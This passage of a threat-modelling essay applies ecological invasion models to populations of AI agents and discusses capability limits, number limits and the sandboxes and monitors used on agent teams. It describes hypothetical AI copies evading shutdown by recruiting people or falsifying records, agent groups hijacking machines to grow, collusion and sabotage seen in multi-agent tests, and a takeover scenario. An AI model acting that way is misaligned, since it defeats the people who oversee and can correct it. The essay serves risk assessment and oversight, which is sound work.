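The *Agensh* experiments, in which the gains shrank as groups grew, suggest the opposite. Treating the share of pandoc tests passed as a success rate gives a β of 0.061 up to 128 agents and 0.043 from 128 to 1,024. Extending the first curve to the largest group predicts a success rate of 56.8%, which is off by less than two percentage points. Yet the two values of β put the critical size in the example at 109 and 248, so a curve that predicts success rates well can still give a badly wrong critical size.

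### Whether a success adds agents in proportion to the group

The main assumption in Crawley and Tanaka's model is that a joint success adds κN agents, so a group of 1,000 gains ten times as many as a group of 100. They have in mind a shared gate, such as a flaw in widely used software. Once the group finds a way through, every agent can use it at the same time to set up new agents.

Many successes would not work like that. If a group steals a key to a paid AI service with enough credit for 100 more agents, it gains 100 agents whether it had 50 members or 5,000. Suppose that every success adds a fixed number of agents, A. The average change in each round is then:

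A × p(N) − μN

Losses grow in proportion to the population, but gains can't exceed A per round, so growth always stops at a size below A/μ. The table uses the success curve from the example and the loss rate of 10%.

| Agents added by each success | Size at which growth stops |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 170 |
| 1,000 | About 2,450 |

In this case, groups grow when they are small and shrink when they are large. When each success adds 100 agents, a group of 16 gains an average of ten agents a round and loses fewer than two, while a group of 10,000 gains 28 and loses 1,000. Testing a small group would therefore overstate the danger of a large one.

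The threshold can disappear even if each success adds more agents as the population grows. In the original example, doubling the population from 463 to 926 raises the chance of success from 20% to 21.9%, an improvement of about a tenth, while losses double. Each success must therefore add at least 82% more agents than before for the larger group to do better than the smaller one. If it adds only 50% more, perhaps because suitable machines are getting scarce, the larger group shrinks. With a β this small, cooperation contributes little to growth, and the threshold depends mostly on the assumption about additions.

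Crawley and Tanaka accept that κ should fall as resources run out, but they hold it constant in their main results. That assumption is close to true for a flaw that exists on a million reachable machines, as long as plenty of those machines remain, but not for a stolen account, a ransom payment or a single cluster of servers. A threat modeller should therefore ask what agents would gain access to from a success.

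### When larger groups are easier to find

The model also gives every agent the same chance of being lost, regardless of population size. That is reasonable if agents disappear because their budgets run out, but less so if larger groups attract more attention from defenders.

The effect of detection depends on how fast the loss rate changes with population size. In the table below, a population of 16 loses 10% of its agents each round, κ is 0.5, and the loss rate changes by a fixed amount each time the population doubles.

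| Change in loss rate per doubling | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 points | About 150 |
| No change | 463 |
| Rises by 0.5 points | About 30,000 |
| Rises by 1 point | None |

Even a modest rise of one percentage point per doubling would cancel the gains from cooperation at every size, so no population would grow. With that rise, a population of 1,024 agents would lose 16% a round instead of 10%. Crawley and Tanaka mention that detection might increase with size but don't work out the consequences.

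The loss rate could also fall as the population grows, as in the earlier example of a response team that can shut down only five agents a day. *Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) cites a field study that found a similar pattern in oak trees, where insects destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small crops and as little as 30% in large ones.

A growing population might go unnoticed at first, attract a response once it reaches a few hundred agents, and then overwhelm the people responding. It could then have several thresholds, so a single critical size would describe it badly.

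### Luck that the whole group shares

Crawley and Tanaka's equation tracks the average population. But in their model the group makes one attempt per round, which succeeds or fails for every agent together, so adding agents doesn't average out the random variation.

A population of 463, with κ at 0.5 and μ at 10%, grows by 40% in a round when the attempt succeeds and shrinks by 10% in a round when it fails. The success rate is 20%, so a typical run of ten rounds has two successes and eight failures. Even if the rate stayed at 20% throughout, the population would end at 1.4² × 0.9⁸, or 84% of its original size, although it breaks even under the formula.

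Roth and Schreiber prove that when every member of a population faces the same random changes, long-run growth from a given size depends on the geometric mean of the growth factors, not the ordinary mean, because the factors multiply over time. Using the geometric mean, agents in the example need a success rate of 23.8% to break even, which a population reaches at about 1,890 agents rather than the 463 given by the ordinary mean. Between those two sizes, most runs shrink, but the average population grows because a few lucky runs become very large.

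The size of each round's gains and losses therefore matters as well as their ratio. If μ were 1% and κ were 0.05, the ratio would still be 20%, but the changes in each round would be small and the typical population would break even at a size of about 530. A modeller needs separate estimates of κ and μ, which the formula for N_crit doesn't require.

A small group can also cross the threshold by luck. Four successes in a row would take 200 agents past 760. In Roth and Schreiber's simulations, populations that started at low densities were more likely to persist when conditions varied more. The chance of persistence rose gradually with the starting size, with no jump at the threshold. A population of 400 agents could therefore still multiply despite being below the threshold of 463, and one of 500 might fail to take over more machines.

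A simulation that follows individual agents could account for shared luck, changing loss rates and limited resources together, and test whether a threshold appears at all. Ecologists already run such simulations for animals. *ASCENT* simulated populations of between 50 and 1,000 individuals on the island of Príncipe, and those that started below about 300 consistently died out. The program's rules for mating, movement and survival produced this threshold without anyone specifying it, whereas Crawley and Tanaka's 463 follows directly from the curve they chose for p(N).

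## Estimating harm from numbers and from individual capability

A population of agents can pass its critical size and do little damage, or do a lot of damage while it is dying out. A threat modeller therefore has to estimate harm separately from growth. Ecologists do this with a formula that Parker and colleagues proposed in 1999, which the National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) sets out:

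I = R × A × E

In the formula I = R × A × E, I is the total impact, R is the area the species occupies, A is its abundance within that area, and E is the effect of each individual. For agents, R could be the number of companies running them, A the average number in each company, and E the damage one agent does in a day. If 200 companies each run 50 agents and each agent steals $10 a day, the total impact is 200 × 50 × $10, or $100,000 a day. The National Academies warn that E is harder to define and measure than R or A.

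The formula assumes that each extra individual does as much damage as the last. Latombe, Catford and colleagues (2022), in *GIRAE*, drop that assumption by adding exponents:

I = R^α × A^β × E₀

E₀ is the effect of a single unit. If β is 1, doubling the abundance doubles the damage. If β is 0.5, doubling adds only 41%, and if β is 2, it quadruples the damage. Introduced predators tend to do most of their harm while they are still rare, which corresponds to a β below 1. Data theft would look similar, because once one agent has copied a company's customer records, a second agent copying them adds little harm.

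### Whether the best invaders do the most damage

*The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (Ricciardi and Cohen, 2007) found almost no correlation between how well species spread and how much harm they did, even though R is in the formula. The study ranked each species from 0 to 7 by the worst damage it had done to native species anywhere. Across 67 species, the correlation between this rank and the rate of spread was −0.04. The correlation with how often introductions succeeded was 0.10. For example, goldfish live all over the world but have caused little known ecological damage. An Asian clam has had strong effects in San Francisco Bay, although it has hardly spread.

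With 67 species, the true correlation with spread could be from about −0.28 to 0.20, so a strong link is unlikely. But the ranks mostly measure how bad the damage was in the worst place, not how many places were damaged. A species that moderately reduced one native fish species in a thousand lakes would rank below one that nearly wiped out a native fish species in a single lake. The result shows that we can't infer E from how well a species spreads, though total damage may still grow with range. Similarly, we can infer little about how much damage each copy of an agent will do from how well the agent copies itself.

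Researchers know less about whether releasing more individuals leads to more damage. *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions* (Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues, 2011) found few data and no clear answer. Among hoofed mammals in New Zealand, the number released didn't predict the damage. In the Great Lakes, researchers blamed declines in native species on six of the nine stocked fish species, compared with four of the 16 others. But most of the stocked fish were salmon and their relatives, so the kind of fish, rather than the number released, could explain the difference.

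A population that can't sustain itself can still do harm while releases continue. For example, domestic cats that people keep releasing interbreed with wildcats and erode the wild population. Similarly, in the earlier scenario where daily releases kept 10,000 agents running, those agents could steal as much each day as 10,000 established ones.

### Many kinds of agent as well as many copies

Releasing more species is different from releasing more individuals of one species. In *Do globally increasing invasion rates threaten ecosystem sustainability?*, Ricciardi (2026) argues that each new species brings another chance of a rare, severe invader, which he calls "ecological roulette". In 17 large lakes, seas and other aquatic ecosystems, about one in ten established non-native species was a high-impact invader. If each new species independently had a 10% chance of being a high-impact invader,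 the chance of getting at least one would be 65% with ten species and 90% with 22.

The AI counterpart of a species is an agent design, a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Suppose that one design in 1,000 would do severe harm. If someone picks a design at random and runs 1,000 copies, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them are dangerous, and otherwise none are. If 1,000 people each run a different design, there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous, but when any are, it is usually only one or two. The average number of dangerous agents is one in both cases, but copying a single design makes harm less likely and more severe when it happens.

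Ricciardi also warns about "sleeper" populations, which stay harmless for years or even centuries until their environment changes. An agent that has sorted invoices safely for a year might become dangerous when its owner lets it make payments. A modeller who had recorded it as harmless would then have to reassess it.

### How different harms respond to numbers

A single value of E can't describe every kind of harm. The table separates three kinds by how the harm changes with more agents or more capable ones.

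| Kind of harm | Example | More agents | More capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Fraud, spam, flooding a website | Add damage until victims run out | Do more damage each |
| Ability-limited | Breaking into a well-defended network | Add nothing if all are below the required ability | One may be enough |
| Overload | Too many agents using one shared system | Do little until demand nears capacity, then cause failures | Can help or hurt |

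#### Additive harm: the Mirai botnet

In 2016, a piece of malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its operators used this botnet, or network of hijacked devices, to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes the simple method Mirai used to spread. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses. When another device answered, the infected device tried ten logins from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If one worked, the infected device reported the address to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai there. Restarting a device removed the infection, so the botnet had to keep infecting devices to maintain its size.

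Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then settled at 200,000–300,000, with a brief peak of 600,000. In September 2016, its attack on the website Krebs on Security exceeded 600 gigabits per second, among the largest on record. If 200,000–300,000 devices took part, each sent only 2–3 megabits per second on average, less than many home internet connections can send.

Later botnets had more devices and generated more traffic from each one. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) estimate that a botnet called Aisuru had infected 1–4 million devices. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*, the record for a single attack reached 29.7 terabits per second in October 2025. That is about 50 times the size of the Krebs attack, although Aisuru had at most 20 times as many devices as Mirai had then.

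Traffic adds up, but a website works normally until the total exceeds what it can handle. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites against such attacks, says one gigabit per second is more than enough to overwhelm a server or website. About 400 Mirai devices could send that much. Cloudflare's network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second, about 17 times the record attack. An estimate of additive harm therefore needs the target's capacity as well as the number of attackers.

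The Mirai botnet is good evidence that weak machines can do serious damage in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because people wrote the program and chose the targets.

#### Overload: when cleverer agents make things worse

Agents can also cause unintended harm by all trying to use the same resource at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents sharing a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents didn't know its capacity. In each round, each agent used a small language model to predict demand from recent rounds, then either tried to use the resource or held back. Johnson compared simple populations with more sophisticated ones, whose agents ran different models, learned from experience and in some versions formed groups.

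The result depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Below about 0.5, the simplest population caused the fewest overloads. Above about 0.6, the most sophisticated populations caused almost none. In the version with groups, the agents usually sorted themselves into two groups of three and one agent on its own, and each group's members tended to act together. Three agents acting together overload a resource with two places but fit into one with four.

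Johnson uses electric cars as an example. A city with seven cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software, but with five stations it should pay for varied models that learn. If five more cars then arrived, the ratio of stations to cars would fall from 0.71 to 0.42, and the varied models would do more harm than good.

However, the comparison favours the simple agents. Johnson set each one's probability of trying to the ratio of capacity to agents, such as two in seven, so whoever set them up had to know both numbers. The learning agents did not have this information. By the standard formula for independent choices, the simple agents would exceed capacity in 32% of rounds with two stations and 36% with five. Johnson also cites a test of the same game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which larger and more capable models did worse.

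Sharing accurate information doesn't necessarily help agents use a resource fully. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that all received the same correct evidence made similar choices and left some capacity unused. Giving every agent the same extra information kept their choices aligned, but information that differed between agents, such as private random numbers, helped. Copies of one model that read the same news are therefore especially likely to interfere with each other.

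### Ten thousand weak agents against ten strong ones

An example with invented figures shows how much the kind of harm matters. Suppose a weak agent working alone cheats people out of $2 a day, and a strong one $500. If each agent finds its own victims, 10,000 weak agents take $20,000 a day and ten strong ones take $5,000. The strong agents would take more in total only if each took more than 1,000 times as much as a weak one.

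If the agents compete for the same victims, the strong group can do more damage. With an exponent of 0.5, the weak agents take 10,000^0.5 × $2, or $200 a day, and the strong ones take 10^0.5 × $500, or about $1,580. The weak group does more damage only if the exponent is above about 0.8.

Now suppose that the agents are trying to break into a well-defended network, and each strong agent has a 5% chance of succeeding within a month. If the attempts are independent, ten strong agents have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The weak agents' chance depends on a number that is very hard to measure:

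| Harm | 10,000 weak agents | 10 strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, separate victims | $20,000 a day | $5,000 a day |
| Fraud, shared victims | $200 a day | $1,580 a day |
| Break-in, if a weak agent's chance is zero | 0% | 40% |
| Break-in, if it is one in a million | 1% | 40% |
| Break-in, if it is one in 10,000 | 63% | 40% |

The two groups are equally dangerous if each weak agent has about a 1 in 19,500 chance of succeeding. An evaluator would need to see about 58,000 failures in a row to rule out a chance that high. Few evaluators can run that many trials, so a modeller has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the task can be split and whether the agents can check their own work.

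### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The best-known argument that large numbers of AIs could be catastrophic comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

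The copies could then find cheaper ways to run themselves and earn money to rent more computers, which might increase their number to billions. To avoid being switched off, they could recruit people to rent servers for them, or falsify a company's records to show that they were still doing its work. Once safe from shutdown, they could develop weapons or take control of existing ones.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against humanity, and leaves the explanation to other essays. This assumption also supports his answer to the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check, which is that it wouldn't matter who owned the AIs if they sided with one another.

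The main practical objection is that capable AI may be too expensive to run in such numbers. OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 333,000 tasks. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, his estimate would fall from several hundred million copies to several hundred thousand.

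This objection is weaker than it was. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10–100 times human speed. He says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. One million such copies could do as much work as 10–100 million copies working at human speed, so a few million could reach Karnofsky's figure. Amodei acknowledges, though, that they might often have to wait for slower software or for events in the physical world.

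The cost objection still applies to the hardest tasks. The same computers can run many copies that think briefly or fewer copies that think for longer. If human-level work requires long reasoning, the developer can't run the largest number of copies at their highest capability. OpenAI's ten thousand agents were also far fewer than a million.

Karnofsky claims that numbers could make up for a lack of superhuman intelligence, but he expects each copy to have skills comparable to those of highly paid scientists, engineers or traders. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't show that numbers could make up for a lack of human-level intelligence, or that mediocre agents are dangerous.

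### Abilities that no single agent has

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They define AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and they call this networked form a "patchwork AGI".

In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent takes the job and asks a second to find company filings and market news. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

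Each agent in this example may lack a tool more than intelligence. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might manage the whole job. But for harm, access can matter as much as intelligence. Suppose one agent in a company can read customer records, another can send emails and a third can approve refunds. None of them could carry out a refund fraud alone, but together they could. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this problem as a gap between checking each agent and making sure the whole system is safe.

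The number of possible combinations of agent types grows faster than the number of types. Ten types can form 45 pairs, and 100 types can form 4,950. Ricciardi makes a similar argument about species. In the Great Lakes, invasive mussels cleared the water, which let more algae grow. When the algae rotted, they used up the oxygen, and botulism bacteria multiplied. The mussels took in the bacteria, an invasive fish ate the mussels, and tens of thousands of water birds died after eating the fish. The same invaders had lived together in Europe for decades with no record of this happening.

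Most combinations won't be dangerous. Ricciardi cites a review that found invading species reduce each other's effects more often than they increase them. Agents also have to communicate before they can combine their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals are meant for a future, large-scale network of agents, not for today's. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. Such an ability could develop slowly, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces better software for dividing the work.

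### The case that the gravest harms need capability

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe expect it to come from a system far more intelligent than humans. Karnofsky summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this argument, in which such a system could design better AI, invent powerful weapons that are quick and cheap to build, and avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

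These feats depend on ideas that weak agents may never have, and a dangerous idea only has to occur once. Even ten million people who had never studied physics wouldn't have designed the first atomic bomb. Adding more copies of one model is just as unlikely to supply the missing idea, because the copies share the same blind spots.

Large numbers also make secrecy harder. Suppose each agent in a plot has a 0.1% chance of giving it away. Ten agents would keep the secret 99% of the time, but 10,000 would keep it only about once in 22,000 attempts. People also tend to get some warning of additive harms. Banks can see fraud rising and tighten their checks, whereas a single capable system might do nothing suspicious until it was too late to stop it.

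The main examples of danger from large numbers also involve capability. The AI copies Karnofsky describes are as able as skilled professionals, the main model in the Hugging Face incident was highly capable, and the cameras in the Mirai botnet ran a program that people had written.

This case is convincing for harms such as inventing a new weapon. No experiment has shown a large group of weak agents doing anything comparable. The case is less convincing for attacks on existing systems, because the ability they require depends on the defences. Mirai required very little ability because manufacturers had shipped devices with passwords that anyone could look up. The timing of AI progress also matters. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Problem* points out that if human-level AI exists for several years before far superhuman AI, the latter will arrive in a very different world. By then,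 defenders might have millions of capable agents of their own.

Once a strong agent has found a flaw and written a working attack, much weaker agents may also be able to run it. In the fraud example, suppose one strong agent writes a script that raises each weak agent's takings from $2 to $20 a day. If the agents target different victims, the 10,000 weak agents would then take $200,000 a day, compared with $25,000 for the weak and strong groups working separately. Assessing the two groups one at a time would miss most of this damage.

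## Setting limits on capability and on numbers

A capability threshold limits how dangerous each agent can be, but the total risk also depends on how many agents run. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance that agents establish themselves below 1% a year. The table shows how many agents people could start in a year within that limit, if each has an independent chance of founding a lasting population. The last column shows the risk if they started 10,000.

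| Chance that one agent founds a lasting population | Agents allowed under a 1% limit | Chance of establishment with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 10% |

A rule that banned only models above 0.01% would therefore allow a 1% risk from 100 agents and a 63% risk from 10,000. A number threshold, which sets a limit or trigger on how many agents run, doesn't account for how capable they are. If it allowed 100 agents of any kind, the risk would be 0.1% with the weakest model in the table and about 10% with the strongest.

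The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. If the agents share a weakness, such as a single stolen key, the real risk is lower than in the table, so the limits are stricter than necessary. If the agents help each other, the limits are too loose. With the steeper of the two Allee curves used earlier (c = 2), a model with a 0.001% chance per agent would reach the 1% limit at about 31 agents instead of 1,000.

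### Rules for plants and ballast water

Governments already regulate introduced species by both traits and numbers. Australia's weed risk assessment scores a new plant on up to 49 questions, such as whether it is a weed elsewhere and whether it can regrow from fragments. Officials admit plants that score below 1, reject those above 6 and investigate the rest. The score doesn't depend on how many plants the importer wants. The EU similarly bans people from keeping, selling or releasing any quantity of a species on its invasive species list.

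This approach works when somebody knows which species is arriving. A ship that pumps in harbour water for stability also takes in whatever lives there, so nobody can screen the species one by one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, therefore limits how many living organisms the water can contain when the ship discharges it. Countries adopted the convention in 2004, and it came into force in 2017, according to DNV's *ballast water management*. IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention* lists the limits in what it calls the D-2 standard:

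| Organisms in the discharged water | Limit |
|---|---|
| At least 50 micrometres across | Fewer than 10 living organisms per cubic metre |
| 10 to 50 micrometres across | Fewer than 10 living organisms per millilitre |
| Cholera bacteria that produce toxin | Fewer than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres |
| *E. coli* | Fewer than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
| Intestinal enterococci | Fewer than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

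(A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump of cells that can grow into a colony in the laboratory.)

The standard takes some account of organisms' traits. It allows a million times as many organisms in the second row as in the first, because a cubic metre holds a million millilitres, and it allows almost no cholera. An AI regulator could similarly set a different maximum number for each class of model.

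However, the D-2 standard limits the density of organisms, not their total number. A ship can legally release nearly 100,000 of the larger organisms if it discharges 10,000 cubic metres, and nearly 500,000 if it discharges 50,000. Similarly, a limit of 100 agents per customer wouldn't cap the total number of agents, because it wouldn't restrict the number of customers.

#### Whether density predicts invasion

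In 2011, the National Academies examined whether the density of organisms in ballast water predicts invasions well enough to set a limit on that density. They concluded that the existing data weren't good enough to reliably estimate risk from density. Across 17 US ports, the number of invaders showed no strong relationship with the number of ships carrying foreign ballast water or with the volume discharged. The estimated number of invasions per organism released differed between ports by a factor of 1,000 or more.

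They couldn't tell whether the relationship didn't exist or the data were too poor to reveal it. The invasion records, for example, covered 1981 to 2006, while the shipping figures covered only 2005 to 2007.

According to the National Academies' *Sources of Variation Influencing the Probability of Invasion and Establishment*, density is one of "scores of variables" that affect whether a species invades and becomes established. A single female crab carrying stored sperm could found a population in a sheltered lagoon, while a huge release into water of the wrong temperature or saltiness could fail.

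The National Academies still thought models could help set a standard. They recommended starting with the species most likely to establish a population from a small release, and revising the limits as data improved. They also expected the relationship between releases and risk to be nonlinear, so the same percentage cut could reduce risk a lot at one density and very little at another.

I draw a similar conclusion for agents. A limit on numbers probably reduces the risk, but it can't guarantee a particular level of risk unless the regulator also knows what each agent can do. AI regulators have an advantage because a company usually knows which model it is running, whereas a ship's captain has little idea which species are in the ballast tank.

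A limit also needs a workable test. At the legal limit for larger organisms in ballast water, a one-litre sample would contain none 99% of the time, so inspectors have to filter far more water. Maritime Professional's *Vessel Ballast Water Management* describes a study of 228 ships from 2017 to 2023 in which almost half the samples exceeded this limit. Nearly all the ships met the limits for smaller organisms and bacteria.

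### What triggers the current AI rules

Most safety rules for advanced AI resemble the weed assessment, because they are based on what a single model can do. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how to meet them.

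The table compares their triggers. It uses the two thresholds that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as recently updated and the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes. The Google DeepMind row refers to the September 2025 version.

| Rules | Triggers about one model | Triggers about numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automating AI research; developing novel biological or chemical weapons | None in these thresholds |
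| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | None in this threshold |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | None |
| EU AI Act, including Annex XIII | More than 10²⁵ operations of training computation; other criteria include abilities, autonomy and tools | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; number of registered end users |
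| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that developers define by capability | None required, but the code lists user numbers, parallel running and interactions with other AI systems as sources of risk |

Only the figure of 10,000 business users in the table resembles a number threshold, and it counts customers instead of agents. A single business could run 100,000 agents. OpenAI's ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem worked for OpenAI, so they wouldn't have added any business users. Reaching 10,000 users creates a presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the European Commission can consider when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk, but it doesn't stop anyone from adding more users.

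Some capability thresholds depend on how many copies of a model are running but don't state a number. OpenAI's Critical threshold assumes that the model has the right tools and access but doesn't specify how many copies may work on the problem. One of Google DeepMind's research thresholds covers AI that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same total cost. A thousand cheap copies might meet that threshold even if one copy wouldn't. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model against the same threshold and reach different results because one ran a single agent and the other ran a hundred.

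None of the triggers in the table specifies how many agents to test together. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI's published group tests on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on mathematics.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. A useful first change would be to state, beside each capability threshold, how many agents the evaluators ran, whether those agents could communicate and how much computing power they had.

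### Pacing capability and pacing numbers

The best-known proposal to slow AI down comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, who wants developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
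- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

One of Amodei's two main reasons is the Hugging Face incident, which involved a large group of agents. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet. His main remedy still concerns capability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested five elements for legislation, none of which limits the number of agents: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

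Other steps by developers also focus on capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* ties the pace of development to stronger safeguards. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Such a pause can temporarily cap the capability of available models, but people can still run more copies of them.

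Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing" as a second measure. A developer would run gradually larger groups of agents in a controlled environment, measure how their success changes with group size, estimate the critical population size, and keep its deployments below it. The developer would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because more capable models need fewer agents to reach the threshold. In their worked example, the critical size is 463 agents, so a limit of 300 would be safely below it. A five-point rise in the success rate lowers the critical size to 90, which would make the same limit far too high.

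#### How a gradual increase could work

The hard part is knowing when to stop adding agents. Suppose that a developer doubles the number of agents after each round of tests, and that they follow the success curve in Crawley and Tanaka's example. Populations grow if the success rate exceeds 20%. To allow for sampling error, the developer stops when the measured rate plus two standard errors exceeds 20%. The table assumes that each measured rate equals the true one.

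| Agents | True success rate | Rate plus two standard errors, 100 trials | Rate plus two standard errors, 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| 32 | 12.2% | 18.7% | 14.2% |
| 64 | 14.3% | 21.3% | 16.5% |
| 128 | 16.3% | 23.7% | 18.7% |
| 256 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 20.8% |

The developer could approve groups of 32 agents with 100 trials at each size, and groups of 128 with 1,000 trials. More testing would let it run more agents, which gives it a commercial reason to test properly. Without an allowance for error, the developer might approve groups of 256, then move on to 512 and cross the threshold in a single step.

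The cost of testing rises quickly, though, because running 1,000 trials with 128 agents means starting 128,000 agents. Crawley and Tanaka accept that testing large groups on hard tasks is expensive, but they still want developers to test each new group size this way before using it.

#### What to measure

"Red teaming" means attacking a system, or looking for ways it could cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Researchers already do this with groups of agents. For instance, experiments with groups of Claude agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) revealed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Crawley and Tanaka classify such work as testing a fixed population because the researchers decide how many agents take part.

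Their "ecological red teaming" asks whether the population could change its own size. Testers would measure three things:

- how the success rate at hacking or escaping rises with the number of agents
- how many more agents the captured computing power could support
- how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents.

A laboratory can measure the first of these more easily than the other two, which depend on computers and defenders outside the laboratory. If it calculates a critical size from its own tests, the result is therefore no more reliable than its guess about everyone else's security.

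#### A thousand agents in sandboxes

Another way to manage a large group of agents is to contain it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The agents could reach the model, the shared code and a shared database only through a gateway.

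These controls correspond to parts of the population model. A sandbox lowers the chance that agents can add others, and monitoring can raise the rate at which unauthorised agents disappear. The gateway is a weakness that all the agents share, which helps their operators because closing it would cut every agent off from the AI model at once.

However, the experiment tested whether the agents could prove a theorem, not whether 1,000 agents would be better than 100 at breaking out. Anthropic had also hit a limit at about 100 agents because more than half the runs of that size on a single shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Moving to separate machines removed that limit, so developers can't rely on such accidental limits to control how fast their agent populations grow.

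### Why number limits are hard to enforce

Regulators first have to decide what to count. Under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rules, Anthropic's team of one lead agent and 999 helpers could count as one agent or as 1,000, depending on how independently the helpers worked. An operator would prefer the lower number. A stricter rule could count every agent that could keep working, and help add others, if it lost contact with its controller.

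Measuring computing power instead would avoid some of these arguments, but it might not track the number of agents, because one processor can run several at once, and more if the model is smaller. Ecologists have had similar trouble with proxies. Wonham and colleagues warn that models of large-scale invasions mostly rely on untested proxies for the number of organisms. In the Great Lakes, one analysis found that invasions rose with shipping tonnage, while another, which used different time intervals, found no clear trend. The National Academies found no proxy that had proved reliable.

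AI regulators could more easily test how well computing records estimate the number of agents. A developer that knows exactly how many agents it ran last month could check whether its records would have given the same number.

#### Splitting the agents between operators

If 100 operators each comply with a 1% risk limit but stay just below it, the chance that at least one of them starts a lasting population is about 63%. On the Moltbook forum, each person controlled about 88 registered agents on average, so the average user would have stayed within a limit of 100 agents per person.

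A regulator could cap the total number of agents in the market and divide that total among operators, as governments do with fishing quotas. Somebody would have to count the agents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That proposal is about security, but inference providers are also well placed to count agents across many accounts. They would have to share information, because an operator could otherwise stay below its limit at each of ten providers while exceeding it overall.

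#### Open-weight models

Limits on the number of agents barely work for open-weight models, because the developer can't count the copies and someone who writes a worm won't comply with a quota. Large hosting companies could still enforce a limit on their own machines, but agents that run on stolen hardware would escape it.

The decision to publish an open-weight model has to account for the largest population of agents that anyone might plausibly run. If that is 100,000 independent agents, keeping the overall risk below 1% requires a chance of no more than about one in 10 million per agent. An evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a single success to support that claim directly. No one is likely to run that many, so open-weight models need a wide margin on capability, and the machines they might reach need better defences.

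#### Lost work

A flat limit on group size would prevent some useful work. Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents 11 days, about nine times as long as the team of 1,000 took. That difference overstates the benefit of size, because the larger team also used a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof. Still, a ban on groups above 100 would have prevented the larger team's experiment, even though its agents had no internet access.

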